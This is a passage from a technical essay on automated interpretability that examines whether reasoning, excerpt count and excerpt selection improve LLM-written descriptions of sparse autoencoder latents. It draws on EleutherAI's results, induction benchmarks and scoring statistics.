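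False conditions added to the descriptions could produce this pattern. The embedding model turns the whole description into one vector, so a phrase about positive sentiment would move the vector towards all kinds of cheerful text and away from idioms. A language model scoring the same description can give the phrase less weight. But longer or differently worded descriptions might have the same effect without any false condition. The embedding score also doesn't always move with the others. Showing the explainer only top examples gave a higher embedding score but a lower fuzzing score than sampling across the whole range. The drop in embedding score is therefore weak evidence on its own that reasoning made the descriptions worse, though it is a reason to read them side by side.

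### What the comparison could have detected

The medians in the table are calculated separately for each prompt, so they don't show how reasoning changed the scores of individual latents. If reasoning raised the scores of a third of the latents by 0.1 and lowered those of another third by the same amount, the median might not change. But writing both descriptions for each latent and keeping the better one would still raise the scores of a third of the latents by 0.1, compared with not reasoning.

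A paired analysis, which takes the difference for each latent first, would reveal this and would also be more sensitive. If the scores under the two prompts have the same spread σ and correlate at ρ across latents, the average difference has a standard error of

SE = σ √(2(1 − ρ)) / √n

With ρ = 0.8 and the same 500 latents, that is about 0.005, so an effect of 0.01 would be close to detectable. Paulo and colleagues don't report such an analysis.

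Pairing would work best if both descriptions faced the same test excerpts, because the choice of excerpts has a large effect on the score of a single latent. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on samples of about 250 latents from each of two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with Google's Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and computed an intraclass correlation:

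ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The numerator is the variance from lasting differences between latents, and σ²_within is the variance of one latent's score from run to run. An ICC near 1 means that latents' scores are stable across runs, and one below 0.5 counts as poor. With new activating excerpts drawn at random, the ICC of detection scores was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus.

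They also paraphrased the descriptions while keeping the test text fixed. Detection scores were consistent, with ICCs of 0.82 and 0.93, but fuzzing scores were not, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27. Wording alone can therefore change a description's fuzzing score, and a reasoning prompt will almost certainly change the wording. Averages over many latents varied much less than individual scores in these experiments, so EleutherAI's medians are probably reliable. The 200 test excerpts per latent should help too. Still, it would be unwise to cite single latents from such a test as cases where reasoning helped.

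A larger sample would not fix the problem of using random inactive text. When the negatives are random, as in the "stop" example, a description gains almost nothing from a correct extra condition but loses the full amount for a wrong one. EleutherAI's second test could therefore detect harm from reasoning more easily than benefit, and a result near zero is compatible with descriptions that became somewhat more precise.

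The choice of model limits the result further. Both tests used quantised versions of Llama, in which the weights are rounded to save memory. The second test used 4 bits per weight. After the first test, EleutherAI suggested that quantisation and model size might explain the overthinking, and planned to look into it. The second test used a quantised model of the same size, so it could not separate the effects of quantisation and size from the effect of reasoning. The same Llama model also did the scoring, so a subtler description would have helped only if Llama could also apply it.

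At least for a quantised Llama 70B with this three-stage script, reasoning did not improve descriptions enough to show up in ordinary scores. Leaving it out was sensible for a project that had to describe millions of latents.

### Time and tokens

Paulo and colleagues don't report how much reasoning slowed them down, but EleutherAI's measurements from July 2024 allow a rough estimate. Each description took an average of 30 output tokens and 3.1 seconds on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. A language model generates output one token at a time, so if most of those seconds went into output, 300 tokens of reasoning would add about half a minute to each description. Describing a million latents on one card would then take more than a year instead of 36 days.

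For a model behind a paid interface, the cost per latent is

C = p_in · n_in + p_out · (n_desc + n_reason)

where p_in and p_out are the prices per token of input and output, n_in is the length of the prompt, and n_desc and n_reason are the lengths of the description and the reasoning. EleutherAI's prompt was about 960 tokens long. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, EleutherAI put the cost of a million descriptions at $3,400. Reasoning of 300 tokens would add $4,500 to that, and a model that reasoned for 2,000 tokens would add $30,000.

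These are large increases in the price of writing descriptions, but scoring them thoroughly costs more. By EleutherAI's figures, having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge five excerpts for each of a million latents cost $2,540, so judging 100 excerpts for each would cost about $51,000. Writing would still cost less than that with 2,000 tokens of reasoning added per description.

Researchers have also become willing to pay more per latent. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to describe the latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with about 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per latent. Its estimated cost is $0.0235 per latent, or $23,500 per million, about seven times EleutherAI's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that price, a project would describe only the latents it needs, and a few hundred extra tokens of reasoning for each would be a modest expense.

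### Newer models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare one explainer's descriptions of the same units with reasoning switched on and off, or at several levels of effort, either for neurons and latents in language models or for units in vision models. Such a comparison may exist in an appendix, but it has not become part of the discussion, which is odd since many current models let users set the amount of reasoning.

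Researchers have instead compared whole models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o to describe single weights. More weights counted as interpretable when stronger models described them, and the share differed by up to about 30 percentage points between models. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, but they also differ in training data and general ability, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning. *SAGE* (2025) avoids this problem by using GPT-5 for both its agent and its baseline, but it studies the effect of letting the explainer run experiments.

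Parkhamchuk and Payne ran the closest thing to a same-model comparison. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 describe 27 latents twice, once in a single step with Delphi and once as an agent that investigated each latent at length. The agent scored 81.6 percent on average, and Delphi scored 83.8 percent. In several runs the agent reached a correct description and then refined it into a worse one, which resembles the overthinking that EleutherAI reported. However, the agent could also run experiments and see its own scores, so the two methods differed in the evidence available as well as in the amount of reasoning.

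A test of reasoning alone would change only the effort setting and keep the same model, latents, excerpts shown and excerpts used for scoring. It should measure the difference in score for each latent over several random draws of excerpts. It would also need a control that uses the same number of tokens to write several quick descriptions and keeps the best, because otherwise a gain might come mostly from the extra tokens rather than from reasoning.

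EleutherAI has since added an option to Delphi that can be used for the harder version of this test. It searches for inactive excerpts similar in meaning to the active ones and, by default, also adds some inactive excerpts to the explainer's prompt. Reasoning would be worth testing both with and without them in the prompt. If the inactive excerpts for the idiom latent included cheerful sentences without idioms, the explainer could work out that cheerfulness alone isn't enough to activate the latent.

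## When reasoning helps to find a rule from examples

Describing a latent is an induction problem, in which the explainer has to infer a rule from a set of examples. Reasoning lets it consider more rules and check each one against those examples.

Checking a rule against the examples helps less when many rules fit them. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning, notes that several rules can fit any set of examples perfectly and still differ from the true one, so it favors the simplest. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out altered rules of arithmetic. The rules they proposed usually reproduced the examples, but few were the true rule. Most models did better when given the rule and no examples than when given 512 examples and no rule.

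### Two rules for the idiom latent

To return to the idiom latent with invented numbers, suppose the text contains 1,000 idioms, 100 of them in cheerful passages. The broad rule is "idioms" and the narrow rule is "idioms in cheerful text". Before the explainer sees any excerpts, the odds in favor of the narrow rule are 1 to 4.

If the software draws its excerpts evenly from all the places where the latent is active, the chance of drawing any particular cheerful idiom is 1/100 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Each cheerful excerpt therefore multiplies the odds by ten:

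odds after n excerpts = (1/4) × (1,000/100)ⁿ

The odds in favour of the narrow rule are 2.5 to 1 after one cheerful excerpt, 25 to 1 after two, and 250 to 1 after three. This inference is sound because three cheerful excerpts in a row would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance under the broad rule.

Now suppose the software shows only the top examples, and that even a latent for all idioms would be most active in cheerful text. The three excerpts would then be cheerful under either rule, so the odds would stay at 1 to 4. An explainer that treats the excerpts as an even sample would still arrive at odds of 250 to 1, making it 99.6 percent confident in a rule that has a 20 percent chance of being right.

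More realistically, only a share q of broad idiom latents would be most active in cheerful text. The odds are then

(1/4) × (1/q)

or 1 to 2 if q is one half. The number of excerpts doesn't appear in this formula, so a hundred top examples would say no more about the question than three.

Careful reasoning doesn't correct the mistake as long as the explainer treats the excerpts as a fair sample, because rechecking them only confirms that they are all cheerful. If the prompt identifies them as top-activating examples, the explainer could give them less weight and leave cheerfulness out of its description.

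### Which mistakes the excerpts can expose

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers increasing by two, and then tested triples like 8, 10, 12. These fit both rules, so they couldn't show that the guess was wrong.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) follows a 1987 analysis by Klayman and Ha in setting out which cases can refute a guess. If the guess is narrower than the rule, only a case that fits the rule but not the guess can refute it. If the guess is broader than the rule, only a case that fits the guess but not the rule can refute it.

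Every activating example fits the rule, so activating examples can show that a description is too narrow if they include a case it leaves out. They can't prove that a description is too broad, although an even sample can make such a description improbable, as in the calculation above. Top examples may also lack the cases that would show a description is too narrow.

The excerpts do contain some negative evidence, because most of their tokens are unmarked. An excerpt for the "don't stop" latent might contain an unmarked "stop", as in "bus stop", which would rule out the description "the word stop". Forty 32-token excerpts contain 1,280 tokens, and checking them step by step should be better than answering quickly for finding the few that matter. But unmarked tokens in cheerful passages can't show whether the idiom latent activates only in cheerful passages.

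### Tests in which reasoning did harm

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models tasks at which people do worse when they think in words. In one, a model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed the same grammar. GPT-4o was right 87.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 percent when it reasoned first (chance is 50 percent). Llama 3.1 70B, the model EleutherAI used as its explainer, fell from 65.9 to 57.1 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse when it reasoned. On a subset of 440 problems, o1-preview reached 57.7 percent, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4o answering directly.

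In another task, models had to learn the labels of ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average without reasoning and 12.5 with it. When it reasoned, it got stuck at about eight correct labels, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule instead of remembering the plates. It caught up once prompted to match plates. An explainer that does the same might propose a neat rule for a latent that is active on an irregular list of words.

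In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction in a broader test. They gave 16 models almost 8,600 problems from nine datasets. Each problem had a few input–output pairs and a new input to complete. Direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often than answers after reasoning. On the two datasets where they could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they added examples.

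Part of the harm seems to come from the distance that reasoning puts between the examples and the answer, regardless of what the models write. When Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. The models were also worse at inferring rules than at applying them. On MiniSCAN, a set of puzzles about an invented language, they inferred the right rule and applied it correctly in 5.3 percent of cases, but 16.7 percent of their answers after reasoning were right, so many correct answers must have come with a wrong rule.

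This limits how far either result applies to explainers. A model can classify a string or complete a pattern without being able to state the rule, and reasoning may interfere with that ability. An explainer has to state the rule anyway, so this interference would matter less. The finding that models are weak at stating rules is more relevant, and that weakness also affects descriptions written without reasoning.

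### A test that asked for the rule itself

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to the explainer's in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed eight models short records of play from chess, poker, dice and blackjack, some with invented rules, and asked the models to state the rules. In chess, for example, an invented rule might let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged three times whether each answer matched the true rule, and the majority verdict was used.

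Most models got more than 90 percent of the ordinary rules right. On the first special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 percent, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25 percent. The gaps were similar in the other games.

However, the comparison is between different models and isn't very even. Three of the four reasoning models were small (QwQ-32B, Grok-3-Mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), while the non-reasoning models included DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max, which are far larger. Size can't so easily explain why OpenAI's o3 also did worse than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own.

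In chess, about half of the reasoning models' errors came from applying arithmetic where it didn't belong. Another 22 to 26 percent came from generalising rules from too few moves, and 15 to 17 percent came from adding constraints that the record didn't support, which amounts to inventing details.

Jin and colleagues explain such errors with a simple model. In one dimension, and with a constant step size γ, it is

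eₖ = (1 − γαₖ) eₖ₋₁ + γεₖ

where eₖ is the error in the model's belief after step k, αₖ is how well the step addresses the remaining error, and εₖ is random noise. A well-aimed step has α near 1 and shrinks the error. Jin and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal length of reasoning, after which the error grows again. With constant α and γ the formula doesn't give that result, because the average squared error either falls steadily towards a floor or rises from the start. A turning point requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones.

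For an explainer, they probably are. Once it has compared its rule with every excerpt, nothing in the prompt can tell it whether cheerfulness matters, so α is close to zero for that question. If the noise has variance σ², the average squared error after N more steps is then

e₀² + Nγ²σ²

and each step makes the description a little less reliable. This is only a model, and real explainers can stop or say that they don't know. But it does show how reasoning could help at first and then add conditions that the excerpts don't support.

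The reasoning models did better when Jin and colleagues gave them a more structured prompt, which had them list the relevant objects, propose rules and then verify the rules on further cases. It also included worked examples without arithmetic and set a limit of 1,000 tokens. In chess and dice, accuracy on the first three special rules rose by 20 to 40 percent, and in most games the reasoning models overtook the others. EleutherAI's prompt had no verification stage, which is one reason to be cautious about attributing its flat scores to reasoning itself.

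### The same models with thinking on and off

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unequal models by running the same Alibaba Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. Each model played 80 games of an adapted version of Wason's game. The games lasted up to 45 turns, and in each turn the model stated a guess and tested a new triple. In a third condition, they prompted the model to make each triple opposite in some respect to the previous one.

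| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, testing opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 61% |

With 80 games per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of roughly five to eight points. All three models did better with thinking, but the gain is clear only for the smallest. Thinking also used about 1,000 tokens per turn, compared with about eight without it.

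Thinking did not make the models test cases that contradicted their guesses more often. For Qwen3-32B, the ratio of such tests to confirming ones fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So the improvement presumably came from making better guesses from the results they had, and an explainer reading fixed excerpts could benefit from that too. It couldn't benefit in the same way from the instruction to test opposites, because it can't run tests.

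Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. A player might see three animals, all vertebrates, and have to discover that the rule is "animal". The best reasoning model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 of 100 games, and the best ordinary model solved 41. Two small reasoning models solved only 12 and 21, fewer than any ordinary model. Models that tested words outside their current guess tended to solve more games. Several of the stronger reasoning models used 24 to 39 percent of their tests to confirm their guess, compared with 66 to 82 percent for ordinary models. Since these are different models, the results don't contradict those of Jhaveri and colleagues, but some of the 34-point gap probably comes from skill at choosing tests, which a model can't use when it is given fixed excerpts.

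### ARC-AGI puzzles

The best evidence that reasoning models can find rules comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In November 2026, the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8. In ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition, the best verified commercial model had 37.6 percent.

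This makes it hard to argue that reasoning generally hurts induction. The 2024 and 2025 tests used old models, and most were easier tests of rule-finding than ARC-AGI-2. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also compared levels of reasoning effort within one model, o3. It used 480 puzzles in text form from a set called ConceptARC, which are of the same type as those in ARC-AGI-2 but simpler. Accuracy rose from 68.3 percent at low effort to 77.1 percent at medium effort, and the rules o3 stated also improved.

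A model that reasons can check a proposed rule much more thoroughly against a puzzle's demonstrations than against a set of excerpts. Each demonstration shows the whole output, so a 10-by-10 grid gives the model 100 cells to check. A wrong rule will usually get at least one cell wrong, and a model that checks can find the error before it answers. The puzzles have also been tested to make sure that people can find the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people with no special training. Nobody checks whether forty excerpts are enough to identify what a latent responds to, or whether a short description of it exists.

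A wrong rule can fit every demonstration, even when the demonstrations are complete. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that encoded their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Beger and colleagues judged that about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7 percent for people. The human figure could be too low, since they couldn't classify about 19 percent of people's rules. They did not test newer models, which may do better.

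*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model tested, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. Some of those failures may be mistakes in applying a correct rule, but others suggest that the model found a rule that works for only some of the grids.

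They also trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the demonstrations. It solved all ten grids in 2 percent of puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58 percent when given 24, which was more than any of the reasoning models achieved with three. Human reviewers had confirmed that three were enough to identify each rule, so the extra examples mainly helped the network learn. For a latent, more varied examples could also eliminate rules that fit the first few.

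### What to expect for latents

Reasoning should help most with latents whose rule is hard to see but easy to check in the excerpts. For example, suppose a latent is active on "coffee", "balloon" and "summer" because each has a double letter. Language models read tokens, not letters, so the explainer may not notice the pattern until it spells the words out, and a quick answer might be "words about holidays". Once it thinks of double letters, it can check whether every marked word has one and whether any unmarked word does too. Reasoning should help in the same way with a latent that is active on the second mention of a name or inside an unclosed bracket.

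Evidence on spelling is mixed, though. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes on tasks about the characters in words. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored above 99 percent on two tasks, but it always reasons, so there is no non-thinking score to compare with. The models were also told what to look for in these tasks, whereas a model finding a rule from examples has to think of spelling before it can check it.

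The activation values listed in EleutherAI's standard prompt could mislead models. Jin and colleagues' models often did arithmetic where none was needed, and EleutherAI's own demonstration makes a similar mistake in its false remark about activation strength.

For conditions of mood, topic or style, reasoning should add little unless the prompt includes inactive text that resembles the excerpts.

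EleutherAI's median scores stayed flat, which is compatible with all of this, because a gain confined to the few latents with a hidden but checkable rule would hardly change the median. A better test would choose such latents in advance and compare the two prompts only on them. They could be found, for instance, by searching an SAE for latents that activate on words sharing a pattern of letters.

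## How many examples to show, and which

More excerpts give the explainer new evidence about a latent, and a different selection can change its description completely. Paulo and colleagues varied both the number and the selection on the testbed they used for reasoning, with the same 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B as explainer. These are the medians for different numbers of excerpts:

| Excerpts shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
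|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

They write that the number of examples "seems to saturate, at least with the explainer model we used". The rise in scores between 10 and 40 excerpts is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the drop between 40 and 60 could easily be chance. Both changes are small compared with the differences between latents. With 40 excerpts, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86.

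The scores may have levelled off because Llama could not make use of more than 40 excerpts, or because the extra excerpts had little to add. Some arithmetic suggests that the second reason would be enough. Suppose a share r of a latent's activations are of a kind that the description ought to mention separately. The chance that n randomly chosen excerpts include none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Share of activations | 10 excerpts | 40 excerpts | 60 excerpts | 400 excerpts |
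|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 55% | 2% |

If every latent had one such use making up 5 percent of its activations, showing 60 excerpts instead of 40 would reveal it for about 8 more latents in every 100. A description that omits the use misses 5 of the 100 active test excerpts, which lowers accuracy by 0.025. The average gain would be about 0.002, too small to see in the table, so scores would level off at around 40 excerpts even with a perfect explainer. Finding uses that make up 1 percent of the activations takes hundreds of excerpts and would barely raise an ordinary detection score.

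Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, still found small gains at 50 examples. They showed the explainer 5, 15 or 50 sentences for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and for SAE latents from the same model. One of their scores, clarity, has a language model write texts from the description and compares the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary text:

clarity = |2 · AUROC − 1|

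Average clarity was 0.56, 0.57 and 0.60 for latents, and 0.63, 0.67 and 0.69 for neurons. For latents, the increase from 0.56 to 0.60 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80 instead of 0.78, and it came with a list of sentences more than seven times as long in tokens.

### Top examples or the whole range

The selection of excerpts made slightly more difference to fuzzing than the number did:

| Excerpts drawn from | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
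|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| All activations, at random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| All activations, evenly by strength | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

EleutherAI had already found in July 2024 that top examples gave worse descriptions of GPT-2 latents than samples from the whole activation range. It explained that descriptions should score higher when the explainer's excerpts resemble the test excerpts. Paulo and colleagues count weak activations as much as strong ones in their test, and they note that a test on strong activations alone would not show the effect. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested mostly on strong activations, using the 20 strongest held-out excerpts and 5 random ones.

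With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of active excerpts that the scorer accepts) and specificity (the share of inactive ones that it rejects). Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top examples had higher specificity but lower sensitivity than those written from examples sampled across the whole activation range. The sensitivity of descriptions from top examples also fell faster as activations got weaker. Sampling the whole range was more accurate on average because it gained more in sensitivity than it lost in specificity.

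Descriptions written from top examples got higher embedding scores, perhaps because the vector for a description that lists several kinds of text lies between the vectors for those kinds and is not close to any of them. Paulo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The "buffer" latent and the food latent

Paulo and colleagues publish one latent for which top examples worked badly and another for which they worked much better than the alternative.

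Llama described the first latent, based on its top examples, as the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", in settings from chemistry to data processing. When given excerpts from across the whole range, it described buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The description from top examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the one from the whole range scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

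If the scorer rejected every inactive excerpt, detection scores of 0.74 and 0.93 mean that it accepted 48 and 86 percent of the active ones, respectively. About half of the latent's activations were therefore probably on something other than buffers. "Buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" have little in common except their first four letters, so the latent may simply respond to that string. Neither description mentions the spelling. An explainer could have noticed it by reasoning about the second set of excerpts, but reasoning about the top examples would not have produced "Buffy".

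The other latent is active in text about food. Given the top examples, Llama described food and events involving food, with details about leftovers, serving and storage. That description scored 0.89 on both tests. Given examples from the whole range, Llama wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than chance.

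To score 0.89 on detection, the scorer must have accepted at least 78 percent of the active excerpts, even if it made no mistakes on the inactive ones. Most of the weakly active excerpts must therefore have fitted a description of food too, so this latent's weak activations were not mostly noise. Llama seems to have missed the topic because it concentrated on the marked tokens, which were probably ordinary function words. The second stage of EleutherAI's reasoning prompt might have helped, because it covers what the whole excerpts have in common, but Paulo and colleagues don't report a description of this latent written with reasoning.

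No single rule for choosing excerpts would have worked for both latents, and a latent's kind isn't known before the explainer describes it. A researcher could generate one description from the top examples and another from the whole range, then keep the one with the higher score. For these two latents, the average detection score would be 0.91, compared with 0.82 from top examples alone and 0.74 from the whole range alone. Paulo and colleagues picked these latents as examples of failure, so the typical gain would be smaller.

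Mixing the two kinds of excerpt in one prompt is a compromise that takes less compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. Other recent papers still use only one kind. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses ten top examples, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses forty excerpts spread across the range.

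### Do weak activations matter?

A description that ignores weak activations would be acceptable if they had little effect on the subject model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured their effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the impact Iᵢ on the network's accuracy and loss for each image i. With the images in order of activation, the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from the top fraction β of N images is

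TI(β) = Σ_{i ≤ βN} |Iᵢ| / Σ |Iᵢ|

The top 0.2 percent of images accounted for 1.5 percent of the impact on average, the top 10 percent for 31 percent, and the top half for 77 percent. The images that activated a neuron weakly also often showed different things from those that activated it most. One neuron was most active on snow and skiing, but at lower levels on dogs and similar animals.

These percentages don't apply directly to latents. A latent is zero on most text, and setting it to zero there changes nothing, so all of its effect comes from the small share of text where it is active. Its weakest activations may also be partly noise. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what a latent seems to represent, especially in smaller SAEs. But Choi and colleagues, who described only top examples, sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended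 on a neuron's weaker activations.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for describing units with several unrelated uses. PRISM selects 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations and groups them by meaning into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster in a separate prompt containing its 20 strongest excerpts, so each unit gets five descriptions based on 100 excerpts in total.

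For 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, measured on texts written from the description, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions from 2023. This comparison favors PRISM, because choosing the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions belong to other neurons. The best of five such shuffled descriptions scored 0.65, as did PRISM's own five on average. On Gemma Scope latents, the best PRISM description scored 0.54, and single descriptions from another method scored 0.58. Clustering should help less with latents if each has fewer unrelated uses than a neuron.

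The PRISM experiments also included excerpts from lower parts of the activation range. The best description scored 0.85 with excerpts from the top quarter and 0.69 with excerpts from the bottom quarter. This is weak evidence about a latent's weak activations, because a neuron is less active than usual on text in the bottom quarter of its range, so text written from an accurate description of those excerpts should get a low score.

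### Activation values and excerpt length

Puri and colleagues found that listing activation values worked slightly better than marking active tokens, raising clarity for latents from 0.57 to 0.59. They note that this contradicts Choi and colleagues, who got lower scores from prompts with values. But Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's old list, which puts a number after every token, while Puri and colleagues put the values of the most active words after each complete sentence. Paulo and colleagues also put the values after the excerpt, and gained about 0.01. Values therefore seem harmless, and possibly useful, as long as they don't break up the text.

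Excerpt length made no significant difference in tests by Paulo and colleagues, but where the excerpt ends may matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ends each excerpt at the active token and includes up to 32 tokens before it, so the explainer can't attribute the activity of a latent for an idiom to an exclamation mark that comes later. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) keeps 18 tokens on each side of the most active token and removes duplicate excerpts, so a sentence repeated on many web pages can't fill the prompt.

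Promoted tokens did little for EleutherAI's scores, but they are more useful for describing what a latent does than for describing when it is active. Puri and colleagues tested descriptions that consisted only of a latent's ten most promoted tokens. These scored 0.38 on clarity, compared with 0.57 for descriptions written from excerpts, but they did better on a test of the latent's effects. In that test, the researchers changed the latent's activation and measured how much more often the described concept appeared in the subject model's output. The largest increase, as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.29 for promoted tokens and 0.21 for descriptions written from excerpts.

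### Worked demonstrations, and another test of reasoning

When Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to describe 1,000 random neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, one demonstration in the prompt worked better than several. They suspected that extra demonstrations make the descriptions less varied, which would hurt when a researcher samples many and keeps the best. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why extra demonstrations also lowered scores when only one description was sampled.

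Puri and colleagues found the opposite for latents. Clarity rose from 0.53 with no demonstrations to 0.55 with one, 0.60 with five and 0.61 with twenty. This gain was larger than the gain from showing 50 sentences instead of 5. The two studies used different units, scores and demonstrations, any of which could explain the disagreement. A demonstration shows the explainer what a good description looks like, so its value probably depends on whether descriptions of that kind score well.

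Choi and colleagues also tested written reasoning, adding a third direct result to EleutherAI's two. On 2,000 random neurons, GPT-4o mini's descriptions had lower simulation scores when the prompt included explicit reasoning steps. They again suspected a loss of variety. But their reasoning prompt had two demonstrations, while their standard prompt had one. In their own tests, adding demonstrations lowered scores even without reasoning, so the extra demonstration may explain some of the drop. The score also came mostly from top examples, so covering weaker activations would hardly have raised a description's score.

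### Inactive text in the prompt

Sampling the whole range can correct a description that is too narrow. Correcting one that is too broad takes inactive text.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the explainer is prompted to list what the strongly activating texts have in common and then rule out anything that also appears in the inactive ones. EleutherAI's reasoning prompt lacks this checking step. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues that also contrasts active with inactive documents. The prompt in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists some of the highest- and lowest-activating documents.

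How similar the inactive text must be depends on the mistake. If a description wrongly fits a share c of inactive text, the chance that at least one of m random inactive excerpts exposes it is

1 − (1 − c)ᵐ

If the vague description of the food latent fits 90 percent of all text, a single random excerpt would probably be enough to show that it is too broad. The description "the word stop" fits far less text. If one random excerpt in 50 contains "stop", a sample of ten has only an 18 percent chance of including the word, so the researcher would have to search for similar text. Inactive text would not help with the "buffer" latent, because the description from top examples was too narrow.

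The instruction to rule out anything found in inactive text is also too crude for some latents. If "bus stop" appears among the inactive excerpts of the "don't stop" latent, the explainer should add a condition to "stop" instead of discarding it. To find that condition, the explainer has to compare the active and inactive excerpts, and written reasoning seems more likely to help with this than with summarising a single set.

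A prompt with excerpts from the whole activation range and similar inactive text should correct both kinds of mistake, but no published test appears to isolate the effect of adding inactive text for latents in language models. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares explanations of image-model latents based on top images with explanations that also use the lowest-activation images. GPT-5.6-Terra then predicts from each explanation which of two new images activates the latent more. The same design would work with pairs of text excerpts.

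### Would a stronger explainer use more examples?

Nobody appears to have varied the number of excerpts and the strength of the explainer in the same experiment. Evidence from prompt formats suggests that stronger models depend less on how researchers present the excerpts. Lee and colleagues rated descriptions from one to five without knowing which prompt had produced them. With GPT-3.5, the average was 3.5 for OpenAI's list format and 4.3 for plain text followed by the active tokens. With GPT-4, it was 4.4 for both.

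Long excerpts may also require a stronger model. The PRISM researchers first tried smaller models and got poor or generic descriptions. Paulo and colleagues kept their excerpts short partly because longer ones would have required either fewer examples or a much more powerful and expensive explainer.

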